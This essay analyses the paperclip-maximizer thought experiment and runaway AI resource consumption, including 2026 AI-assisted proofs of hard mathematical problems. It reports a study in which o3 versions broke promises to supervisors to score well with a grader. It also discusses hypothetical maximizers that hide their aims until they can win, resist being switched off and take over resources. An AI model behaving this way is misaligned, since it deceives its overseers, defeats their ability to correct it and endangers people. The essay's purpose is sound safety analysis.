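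Even researchers who take this possibility seriously do not expect a pure reward maximizer. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several idealized motivations of this type but predicts that real systems won't have clear-cut versions of them. A model with mixed motives might not take any of them to the extremes that the theorems describe. But as with the agent that gave clean air a small weight, the mixture protects what people care about only if it includes the right motives and gives them enough weight.

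### Understanding what people want

The paperclip machine also strikes many people as implausibly stupid. A current language model can easily explain that the owner of a paperclip factory does not want the biosphere dismantled, even if the owner never said so. It learned this from human writing, in which people often leave their wishes unstated. On this view, the variables missing from the stated goal are not effectively omitted, because the system knows about them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a 2024 talk titled *Debunking the "dumb superintelligence" myth*.

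This is a serious objection to the information bound. Human preferences have a lot of structure, and a model that has learned it can judge outcomes that nobody has described to it. The theorem rules this out by assuming that outcomes are unrelated. If developers could use a model's understanding of people as its objective, they might not have to supply most of the missing information themselves.

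The usual reply is that a system can understand what people want without acting on it, just as someone who sells fake medicine knows that customers want to get better. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, while the other copy's documents described the reverse. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

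A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In both cases, the late version had learned what OpenAI's leadership wanted, but it mostly did what it thought would score well. In another example, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the model decided to ignore a user's request for an odd number when a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

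This is good evidence that understanding is not enough, at least without safety training. It also counts against a strong reading of Turner's argument, because the model's behavior evidently depended on its beliefs about its grader. It doesn't show that the model valued reward for its own sake, since Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how much behavior changes with beliefs about the grader, whatever the motive. The tests also didn't involve resources. A model like this would presumably use fewer servers if it believed the grader was counting them, but might not otherwise.

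### Errors that follow no goal

A system could also fail without pursuing any goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how often this happens by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of an agent's error that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Suppose the right server for a job costs $10. An agent that rents a $14 server every time has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its average squared error is 16. An agent that rents a $6 server half the time and a $14 server the other half is right on average, but its variance is 16, so its average squared error is also 16. The paper defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

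The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Task difficulty might have explained this, since hard tasks take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

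Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or slightly less coherent on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

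Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This matters for runaway consumption because turning much of the planet into equipment would take a very long series of steps toward the same end, whereas an erratic agent is more likely to waste money in bursts.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the paper's measure of incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the errors are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly incoherent by this definition, but it rarely fails and could be a formidable optimizer. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or improved as models grew.

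In the comments under RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that the accompanying blog post was sloppy. The author defended the results, noting that greater intelligence went with greater incoherence in two of the three settings in the paper's main figure on model size. However, one of those settings is the toy optimizer and the other is a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organizations. The finding about longer tasks is much stronger, although *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for it, which is that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more answers than a short one, whichever model produces it. The models also date from 2025, and developers have since built systems that stay on track through much longer tasks.

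Even if the trend continues, the paper does not rule out runaway consumption from a misspecified objective. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks, which mostly had clear right answers, involved no meaningful misspecification. They divide bias into two gaps, one between a model's behavior and its training objective, and the other between that objective and what the designers intended. More capable models should have a smaller first gap and less variance, but greater capability does not correct an objective that leaves something out. The researchers worry that the second gap would come to dominate the errors of very capable systems.

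## Does the paperclip maximizer need to conquer anyone?

The paperclip maximizer pursues its objective without error, so all the harm it does comes from the objective itself. In most tellings it ends up killing everyone. It is less clear whether it has to defeat people first. The answer affects how much warning people would get and whether they could still save themselves by switching it off.

### Bostrom's machine

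In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He argues that it need not want anything that people want, and could care only about paperclips. He later imagines a well-meaning team of programmers producing such a machine by mistake. It begins turning "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

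Bostrom says the first superintelligence might be able to thwart any interference, whether by killing other agents, persuading them or blocking them. His paperclip story doesn't describe how people die or whether they fight back. He also expects the machine to resist any attempt to change its goal. An agent judges a proposed change by its current goal, and a machine that stopped caring about paperclips would make fewer of them.

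Paperclips were a deliberate choice. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), an encyclopedia entry, explains that nobody is likely to build a machine with this goal and that paperclips stir little emotion. If the machine were curing cancer or winning a war, readers might argue about whether the result justified the harm.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the general problem infrastructure profusion, meaning that a machine turns large parts of the world into equipment that serves its goal. The same chapter describes another failure, perverse instantiation, in which, for example, a machine told to make people smile paralyzes their faces. In a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher John Danaher treats infrastructure profusion as a special case of perverse instantiation, although the paperclips, unlike the smiles, may be just what the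 makers wanted. Bostrom argues that even an order for a fixed number of paperclips might not prevent infrastructure profusion.

He calls such failures malignant. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, explains that a malignant failure involves human extinction and so allows no second try. It also requires a great deal of success first, because most faulty machines just don't work, and developers have to build an extraordinarily competent agent before it can fail in this way.

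### Yudkowsky's molecular shapes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, tells a version of the story in which nobody asks for paperclips. An AI system comes out of training with a preference for some tiny molecular shape, which might happen to look like a paperclip, and it fills all the space it can reach with copies of that shape.

Yudkowsky's lesson is that developers don't get to choose what goals the system ends up with, whereas Bostrom's story is easy to read as a warning about careless instructions, which better instructions might fix. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, develop this idea in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they argue that training could leave an AI with a strange internal preference that it satisfies best through something as different from human flourishing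 as sucralose is from sugar. People evolved a taste for sweetness because sugar gave them energy, but later invented sweeteners that provide almost none.

A paperclip maximizer and a system that makes molecular shapes could both use unlimited matter and energy, so they would consume much the same things. The paperclip maximizer could have more human allies, because a factory owner wants at least the first few million paperclips and might defend the machine for a while. Nobody wants the molecular shapes, so the system that makes them would have to hide what it was doing, offer people something else in return, or overpower them.

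### Two ways to die

On one view, a paperclip maximizer would defeat people because they might stop it. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with almost any final goal would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to itself. Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. He thinks that taking humanity apart would be easier than watching everyone closely enough to prevent this.

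In a passage that *Superintelligence 12* reproduces, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that stories of AI takeover parochially project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and asks why clever robots would want to depose their masters or take over the world. This is a fair objection to stories about a machine that seeks power for its own sake. It is weaker against Bostrom's argument, in which the machine's goal is to make paperclips and it removes people only because they could reduce the number of paperclips.

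Pinker's objection is even weaker against the side-effect reading, in which the machine has no interest in people and they die because it uses up what they need to live. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

A paperclip maximizer might keep building factories because each one raises its score. It would start with the cheapest sites, many of which are flat, close to water and already used for crops. Its mines, furnaces and power stations would then compete with people for ore, water and electricity. People could go hungry at this stage without the machine doing anything to them directly.

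If fuel runs short, the machine can build fusion plants, and the next limit is heat, because nearly all the energy that machinery uses ends up as heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only when it gets hotter, so every lasting increase in fusion power warms the planet. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, analyze how this would limit life on any Earth-like planet whose inhabitants' energy use kept growing exponentially. Yudkowsky and Soares use the argument in their book, and Yudkowsky repeated it on the podcast *Hard Fork*, saying that if fusion plants and computing centers expanded unchecked, "the humans get cooked in a very ...", as *Forget woke chatbots* reported.

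The machine would have some reason to limit the warming, since hot equipment works badly. But it would choose the temperature that suited its equipment, and a steelworks can run in heat that would kill crops and people.

Human bodies hardly matter as raw material, despite Yudkowsky's best-known line, that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". An adult contains about 4 grams of iron, enough for perhaps four small paperclips. All of humanity contains roughly 30,000 tonnes, about ten minutes' output from the world's steelworks. Soares argues from energy instead. He recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. By that estimate, burning all life on land and sea would yield about as much energy as Earth receives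 from ten days of sunlight. A completely indifferent machine would still burn it, as long as collecting it took less energy than it yielded.

### What each reading predicts

A machine that expected to fight people would have reason to hide its aims until it could win. Bostrom warns in his 2012 paper that an agent might cooperate with people while this served its goal, and that its behavior would "instantly take a sinister turn" once destroying them served it better. People would see few early warnings, and some of the machine's behavior would reassure them. The best hope would be that a weaker system attacked too soon and failed.

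A machine that kills only as a side effect has no reason to hide its activity. Its factories show up in satellite images, its purchases raise the price of steel, and its power stations warm the rivers that cool them. The harm also grows with consumption, so mild harm comes before fatal harm. The accounting agent that spent $50,000, for example, did not try to conceal the bill.

The readings also differ on what the machine does when someone tries to switch it off. On the conquest reading it stops them, while on the pure side-effect reading it keeps building and doesn't interfere. It is hard to see why a capable maximizer wouldn't interfere, because a machine that is off makes no paperclips. If it understands what the switch does, it has the same reason to prevent a shutdown as to protect a furnace. The pure side-effect machine must therefore be unable to plan around people, indifferent to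 being switched off, or confident that nobody will try.

If people manage to stop the machine late, they gain much more on the side-effect reading than on the conquest reading. Switching it off when it has covered a tenth of the world's farmland saves the other nine tenths. On the conquest reading, stopping it early may prevent nearly all the harm, but nobody can stop it after it has won.

### Would anyone let it get that far?

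The side-effect reading, in which people die only because the machine uses up what they need to live, overlooks human resistance. Farmers would lose their land and cities would lose their electricity long before the planet became unlivable. People would go to court, cut the cables and eventually bomb the power stations. The machine would either overcome this resistance, which amounts to conquest, or be stopped while most people were still alive.

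A defender of the side-effect reading needs to explain why conquest would be unnecessary, and so why people would fail to resist or would resist too late. Saying that the machine would win does not explain this. That claim is also disputed, and a review in Lawfare lists it among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems would not even need to be much smarter than people, because they could come to outnumber people and control more resources, but this only supports the view that conquest is feasible.

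A paperclip maximizer might not need to conquer anyone if it grows too fast for people to stop it. Suppose its industry doubles in size every year, and people recognize the danger when it reaches 1% of the size that would kill them. Growing from 1% to 100% takes about 6.6 doublings, so they have about 6.6 years to act. If the industry doubles every week, they have about 6.6 weeks.

In the classic story, as Asterisk's *More Was Possible* recounts it, an AI improves itself extremely fast. But here heavy industry would have to grow, and concrete takes time to set however intelligent the builder is. *The industrial explosion* distinguishes the two kinds of growth, arguing that AI can transform the world quickly only if robot factories also build more and better robot factories. Forecasts of fast software progress therefore don't establish that physical growth would be fast. Even seven weeks is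 long enough to switch off a machine that does not resist, so speed supports the side-effect reading only if something else makes people hesitate.

Dependence on the machine might keep people from switching it off. If the same system ran hospitals, water supplies and food deliveries, switching it off could kill many people immediately, while leaving it on would do slower and less certain harm. A government could reasonably put off the decision for years. This argument works well for a general-purpose system that people rely on, but poorly for a machine that makes only paperclips. It also weakens as the danger grows, because people facing certain death would accept a very harmful shutdown, and they would have had time to build replacements.

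Owners who profit from a machine have a more straightforward reason to keep it running. *The industrial explosion* predicts enormous incentives to let robot industry grow, since cheap physical labor could relieve hunger and disease and give everyone the comforts of the very rich. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, once said it was fairly likely that data centers and power stations would cover the Earth's entire surface before too long. In the passage, which David Stairs quotes from Cade Metz's 2021 book *Genius Makers*, Sutskever describes expansion at the owners' request rather than a machine that escapes them. The owners have a data center full of very clever AI systems, and the first thing they ask is "Can you please go and build another one?"

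A paperclip maximizer would not have to defeat anyone if its owners wanted it to keep running, because they would fight the lawsuits and call the police on its behalf. But the owners would need customers. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* objects that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimizing, and paperclips would become worthless long before they filled a county. Owners would be more likely to keep expanding production of computing power, because people keep finding new uses for it. They might also keep building after it stopped making sense for them as a group, if each feared falling behind the others.

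Finally, people might stop the machine too late. Waste heat stops accumulating when the power goes off, and the planet slowly cools, but cooling doesn't bring back extinct species or lost soil. For this to kill everyone, though, the damage would have to become fatal before it became alarming. Large consumption alone doesn't imply that, but it can happen when harm is delayed or when a system collapses past some threshold.

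These replies make it quite believable that AI-driven industry could do immense damage without overpowering anybody, especially if people wanted what it produced. *What failure looks like*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a related "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes society better at getting what it can measure and no AI takes its creators by surprise. The replies are much less convincing at explaining extinction, because they require several unlucky conditions at once. They apply least to a literal paperclip maximizer, since hardly anyone would depend on it or profit from it for long. It would almost certainly have to overcome people or be stopped.

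A paperclip maximizer could overcome people without a war. Bostrom's list includes persuasion and blocking, and a machine that had quietly made itself impossible to switch off could then ignore everyone. Nobody could stop it because it had already overcome them, but the deaths that followed could still be a side effect of its resource consumption.

### The price of leaving people alone

Even a machine that nobody can stop might not kill everyone, because sparing people could take very little of its resources. Christiano makes this argument in the comments under Soares's post. He guesses that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth livable would be a larger sacrifice, but he thinks it would delay the AI's expansion by something like a month, a tiny loss compared with the resources of space. A very slight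 preference for human survival would be enough for the AI to spare people. He notes that humanity would willingly spend far more than a trillionth of its resources, or about $100 a year, on things like protecting nature.

Christiano still thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. He thinks an indifferent AI might kill people for resources, but he considers several alternatives more likely. AI systems at war with each other might strip the Earth because a few days' lead could decide the outcome. A fairly weak AI might kill people, or carry out threats against them, to win control. Or an AI might have a goal that conflicts with human survival, such as turning this planet into a data center. He finds a climate ruined by rapid industrialization a much more plausible side effect than Soares's suggestion that an AI would enclose the sun and let the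 Earth freeze.

Soares replies that a slight concern for something like humans might not save actual humans. People who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to prevent wild animals from suffering, and an AI could similarly replace humanity with a version it preferred. He also doubts that AI systems would fight long wars over resources, because he expects one of them to gain a decisive lead quickly. The online *Resources for Chapter 5* of his book with Yudkowsky argues that AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly.

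The paperclip maximizer by definition values only paperclips, so it would take the resources people need to survive even for a gain of one part in a trillion. Christiano's argument is about the systems that people might actually build, whose preferences would probably be messier. If he is right, those systems are less likely than the paperclip maximizer to kill people as a side effect of consuming resources, and more likely to kill them in fighting than as a side effect.

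### Would it know what its makers meant?

Bostrom accepts that a machine able to redesign the planet's industry could surely work out that its makers didn't want this. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Danaher quotes, he writes that a machine built to make people happy may understand that its programmers meant something else, but "will care about what we meant only instrumentally". The experiments on OpenAI's o3 found a milder version of the same gap between knowing what people want and caring about it.

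One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* objects that a machine might be told to make ten paperclips without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world. If it can't correctly interpret the second half of that order, there is no reason to think it can interpret "make ten paperclips" either. This is a good reply to stories in which a machine follows one phrase brilliantly but misreads the next. It doesn't address Yudkowsky's version, in which the machine understands the whole order but its goal is still to make molecular shapes.

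Bostrom expects a machine that understands its makers to foresee that they would object to its plans and interfere, and so to pretend to share their wishes until it is strong enough to ignore them. A machine clever enough to cover the Earth in factories is therefore unlikely to blunder into doing so in full view. Concealment is useful to any maximizer that understands people, including one that would harm them only as a side effect, and not just to one that sets out to conquer them. Danaher warns that if good behavior may always be a pretense, no amount of it can show that a system is safe, and it becomes hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

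## What could a goal of proving a theorem consume?

The only input to a search for a proof is computation, which takes machines and energy. The proof itself is a text that takes up almost no room, and one copy is enough, whereas a paperclip maximizer needs metal to make its paperclips. If asking a powerful optimizer for a proof is dangerous, the danger therefore comes from the search.

More computation never seems to hurt a program's search for a proof. The program can leave extra processors idle, so they can't lower its chance of finding one, and an objective that ignores their cost gives it no reason to refuse them.

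The designers can't work out in advance how much computation is enough. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. This means no general formula can give a maximum length for a statement's shortest proof. With such a formula, a computer could settle the question by checking every text up to that length. If a statement has no proof, a program told only to find a single proof of it will search until its resources run out.

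### From Minsky's chess machine to the Riemann hypothesis

The idea is older than the paperclip machine, but the account of its origin is partly hearsay. In 2015, Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, recalled a conversation with Marvin Minsky from about 1990. Minsky told him that a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of converting the resources of the universe into computers, and compared this to an infant learning language as a subgoal of getting a drink of water. Luke Muehlhauser quotes Drexler's recollection in *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*.

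Muehlhauser also quotes Minsky's own 1983 afterword to Vernor Vinge's *True Names*. Minsky warns there that a slight accident of careless design could lead programs designed to make themselves increasingly powerful to put their goals ahead of ours. The passage doesn't mention chess or turning the universe into computers.

People usually credit Minsky with the version about the Riemann hypothesis too, but an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, says only that it "possibly originates" with him, in slightly different words. Yudkowsky (2001) gave the scenario its name in print, the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. In his version, someone asks an AI to solve the problem, and it kills humanity by turning all the matter in the solar system into computronium, hypothetical matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. He presents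 this as an example of an error that people frequently asked him about, so he may not have been the first to think of it.

Yudkowsky was less worried about it than the name suggests. He saw two ways it could happen. In one, the AI wants to help people and works on the theorem at someone's request, but fails to notice that dismantling the solar system would kill that person. Yudkowsky thought that such mistakes would become rarer as AI became more intelligent, and that laboratories would see many harmless ones first. Even a crude check on how many grams of matter a plan would affect could prompt the AI to think harder about the consequences.

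In the other case, the programmers make proving the theorem the AI's highest goal, perhaps its only one. Yudkowsky called this "sheer gibbering stupidity". People want a proof for other reasons, and they don't want it badly enough to kill six billion people, but the AI would have the goal without those reasons. This is another example of the omitted variables problem. Yudkowsky's reassurance therefore depends on programmers being able to choose an AI's highest goal. He later doubted that they could, as his story of the molecular shapes shows.

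Yudkowsky also wrote that converting the whole solar system might make only an extremely minor difference to how well the machine achieved its goal, but would still be worth doing if the goal gave no weight to the way things are now.

Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Bostrom retold the scenario in *Superintelligence*, again with the solar system as the raw material. In Drexler's recollection the machine consumes the universe, and in another common version it consumes only the Earth. None of these versions includes a calculation of how much computing the task would need.

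### How much would perfect chess take?

The resources needed to solve chess are easier to calculate than those needed to prove a theorem, because chess has a finite number of positions. An estimated 5 × 10⁴⁴ or so are legal. A complete table would record whether each legal position is a win, a loss or a draw.

Physics sets a minimum energy for this kind of work. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release a certain amount of heat:

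energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, the Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the machine performs just one irreversible bit operation for each position, the whole table takes

5 × 10⁴⁴ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.45 × 10²⁴ joules

The Earth absorbs sunlight at a rate of about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, so the calculation would use all of it for about 140 days. That is more energy than humanity would use in 2,000 years at the present rate. The question about a board game is harmless, but answering it this way would leave no sunlight for crops, and nearly everyone would starve.

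In practice, computing such a table would take much more energy, because working out the value of a position takes many operations and today's chips use far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit. If each position took a thousand operations, each using a thousand times the limit, four and a half months would become about 380,000 years. The machine would also have to store the table. Even at one silicon atom per result, the table would weigh about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, more than four times as much as the Earth's atmosphere.

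But the machine may not need the table. To play perfectly from the opening position, it needs only one good reply to each move its opponent might make, so it can ignore most positions. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but the researchers who solved it in 2007 needed only about 10¹⁴ calculations, or one for every five million positions. At the Landauer limit, the same saving in chess would cut the energy needed from four and a half months of sunlight to about two and a half seconds of it, which nine large nuclear reactors could supply in a year. The limit applies only to operations that destroy information, so computers that avoid such operations could in principle use less.

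The figure of four and a half months therefore shows that a simple, finite goal can require a planet's worth of energy if the machine uses a bad method. It is not a forecast. A better method can reduce the energy by a factor of millions, but a maximizer has a reason to look for one only if it lacks the energy for the bad method or if the better one is quicker. Chess at least has a limit, because more computers can't improve a machine's play once it knows a perfect move for every position it can reach.

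### The Riemann hypothesis in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs where it equals zero) describe how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for this purpose lie on one vertical line.

In the summer of 2026, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. His later messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

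Claude did not prove the hypothesis but improved a related result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that bound to 67.2%. Of the 60 or so copies, two developed the main ideas, 13 contributed to them and 30 tried to find new ideas but failed. The rest checked the arguments or helped write the paper.

Claude tended to stop too soon, unlike the theorem-prover in the thought experiment, which never stops looking for more resources. Scientific American reported that Claude quickly gave up on the hypothesis and turned to the related question. Anthropic suggests that Claude had learned in training that open problems are hard and AI models are limited, and that the encouragement helped it overcome its doubts.

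Three months later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate programs had checked the reasoning.

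Alpöge guided the work. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that he brought Claude to the right line of attack, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The letter's timeline of the main advances covers about six weeks, from October 6 to November 16. *Quanta Magazine* described months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance, according to the summary of its report in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

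### How much computing did it take?

Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power the proof took. The Grey Enlightenment post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains about this omission. The blogger had spent $1,300 on AI subscriptions and extra usage for a much smaller mathematical result, and guessed that Alpöge's proof took at least 1,000 times as much computation. If that guess is right, the proof would have cost more than a million dollars at the same prices.

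The length of the proof gives a rough minimum. If Claude wrote each line once, and a line averages 20 tokens, the finished code contains about 340 million tokens. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that OpenAI's public price for its GPT-6 Astra model works out at $50 per million output tokens. At that price, the code would cost about $17,000 to write. Failed attempts, planning and rereading must have increased the total, perhaps many times over.

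OpenAI has disclosed more about a comparable problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which its agents solved in September. The problem is whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. They can, because the speed of a fluid that starts out smooth can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives figures for this effort and for an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

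| Effort in 2026 | Agents | Time | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, first attempt | about 60 | a day and a half, after a first session | 31 million |
| Euler equations | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | not disclosed |
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | about 88 hours | about 130 billion |
| Riemann hypothesis, proof | not disclosed | about six weeks | not disclosed |

At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, the tokens from the first Riemann attempt would cost about $1,550, and those for Navier–Stokes about $6.5 million. Both companies used unreleased models with no public price, so these figures are only for comparison. OpenAI executives put the cost of Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

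A few million dollars is a lot to spend on a theorem, but it is a negligible share of the Earth's resources, let alone the solar system's. Even if Alpöge's proof cost a hundred times as much as OpenAI's, a single large company could have paid for it.

### Was the thought experiment wrong?

The Riemann hypothesis turned out to be a poor example. It was a natural choice in 2001, when mathematicians had failed to prove it for well over a century and nobody could say what a proof would take. But Claude helped prove it in a year when no AI system could attempt an engineering project as large as turning a solar system into computers. A machine that could do that would probably find the proof long before it finished building, and would then have no use for the computers.

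Ideas also seem to have mattered more than hardware. Suppose a program searches for a proof blindly, with only two choices for each line. Doubling its computing power lets it check proofs one line longer, so a billion billion times as much computing power adds about 60 lines. The finished proof has 17 million lines. No amount of computronium would have made blind search work, and the problem became manageable through a way of choosing promising steps. However, a pure maximizer with nothing better to try would still pursue the extra 60 lines, just as Yudkowsky's machine would convert the solar system for an extremely minor gain.

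Someone who finds the scenario convincing can also choose a harder problem, or a statement that has no proof. The machine might be unable to estimate how hard its problem was, and might gather computers first in case it needed them. The delay wouldn't count against it if its objective didn't reward finishing early.

The events of 2026 don't test this possibility, because Claude was not a maximizer free to acquire resources. People decided when it should start, how long it should continue and how much computing it could have. A system whose only goal was to prove the Riemann hypothesis would not have needed Sumner to tell it to keep going. A fairer test would be to give an agent a hard theorem and an account for renting servers, without mentioning cost, and count the servers it rents.

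The effort at OpenAI grew quickly because its staff expanded it. They started on September 1 after hearing rumors that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that carry million-dollar prizes. At first they spread their agents over all the open ones. After some agents solved the Euler problem, the researchers moved others from the remaining prize problems to Navier–Stokes. They also replaced the model with a better-trained version partway through. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, but OpenAI kept them isolated and monitored. This is more like the owners Sutskever describes asking for another data center than a machine taking one.

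In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared its proof to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. He argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Williams points out that this ability might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming.

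This warning is about what AI can do, not how much it consumes. Proving the theorem with modest resources is evidence of greater ability than proving it with enormous ones. If Yudkowsky is right, the proof brings us closer to a system that could convert a solar system, even though it also shows that no system had a reason to convert one to prove this theorem.

### More digits of pi

A proof at least ends the original task. In 2001 Yudkowsky noted that many of the usual reasons for a machine to preserve itself and become more powerful assume a goal that it can serve better by continuing to act. He contrasted this with a "once-off" goal, which nothing can undo once the machine has achieved it. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is such a goal, because a valid proof stays valid. Once the machine has found a proof, its own survival no longer serves its goal.

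Yudkowsky was unsure what such a machine would do next, because all its possible actions would have a value of zero. He thought it would most likely become inactive, keep pursuing some leftover subgoal or act at random. If the leftover subgoal was to build more computers, the machine could use a lot of resources.

By contrast, a goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible can never be completed, because pi has infinitely many digits. About 40 are enough to calculate the circumference of the observable universe to within the width of an atom, and people have already calculated hundreds of trillions. Nobody has a practical use for most of them, but a machine that scores a point per digit gains as much from each new digit as from the first.

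The machine would also run out of room to store the digits. Each decimal digit takes about 3.3 bits, so if every atom in the Earth could hold one bit, the planet could store about 4 × 10⁴⁹ digits. Storing more would require matter from beyond the Earth. A better method might remove the need for more storage in chess or the Riemann hypothesis, but a faster way to calculate digits would only fill the Earth sooner.

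The safety of the request therefore depends on whether it has a stopping point, a detail that people could easily overlook. Ordinary computers have already calculated a trillion digits of pi, but a request to "calculate as many digits of pi as you can" has no end. Even if asked for only a trillion digits, a maximizer could use extra computers to keep checking them, since it can never be quite certain that they are all right.

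## Does a finite goal limit consumption?

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a paperclip machine asked for a million paperclips, instead of as many as possible, would still use more than the tonne or so of steel that a million small paperclips take. The machine can never be completely sure it has filled the order, because it may have miscounted or its memory of making the paperclips may be false. If its score depends only on whether the paperclips exist, another count always raises its expected score slightly, so it keeps building equipment to check instead of stopping. *Superintelligence 12* gives the same argument for an order of ten.

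Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, applies this to the Disney version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Suppose the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and still has buckets available. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so the broom fetches more water.

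Part of the problem is that the broom's score leaves out things Mickey cares about. Soares imagines that Mickey's own scoring would subtract 10 points for a flooded workshop and a million if someone died. He also points to a second, less obvious fault. The broom's goal is open-ended even though extra buckets earn no points as such, because the broom maximizes its expected score. Here that is the probability that the cauldron is full, which can always go a little higher.

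### The price of certainty

Suppose that R units of resources give the machine a success probability of 1 − 1/R. With 1,000 units it succeeds 99.9% of the time, and with 2,000 units 99.95%. If resources cost it nothing, more is always better. Now suppose each unit costs c, on a scale where a completed order is worth 1. The machine then maximizes

1 − 1/R − cR

When the machine has R units, one more raises the chance of success by about 1/R² and costs c. The machine stops buying when 1/R² = c, or R = 1/√c.

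| Price per unit (c) | Units used (1/√c) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| one ten-thousandth | 100 | 99% |
| one millionth | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| one trillionth | 1,000,000 | 99.9999% |
| zero | no limit | approaches 100% |

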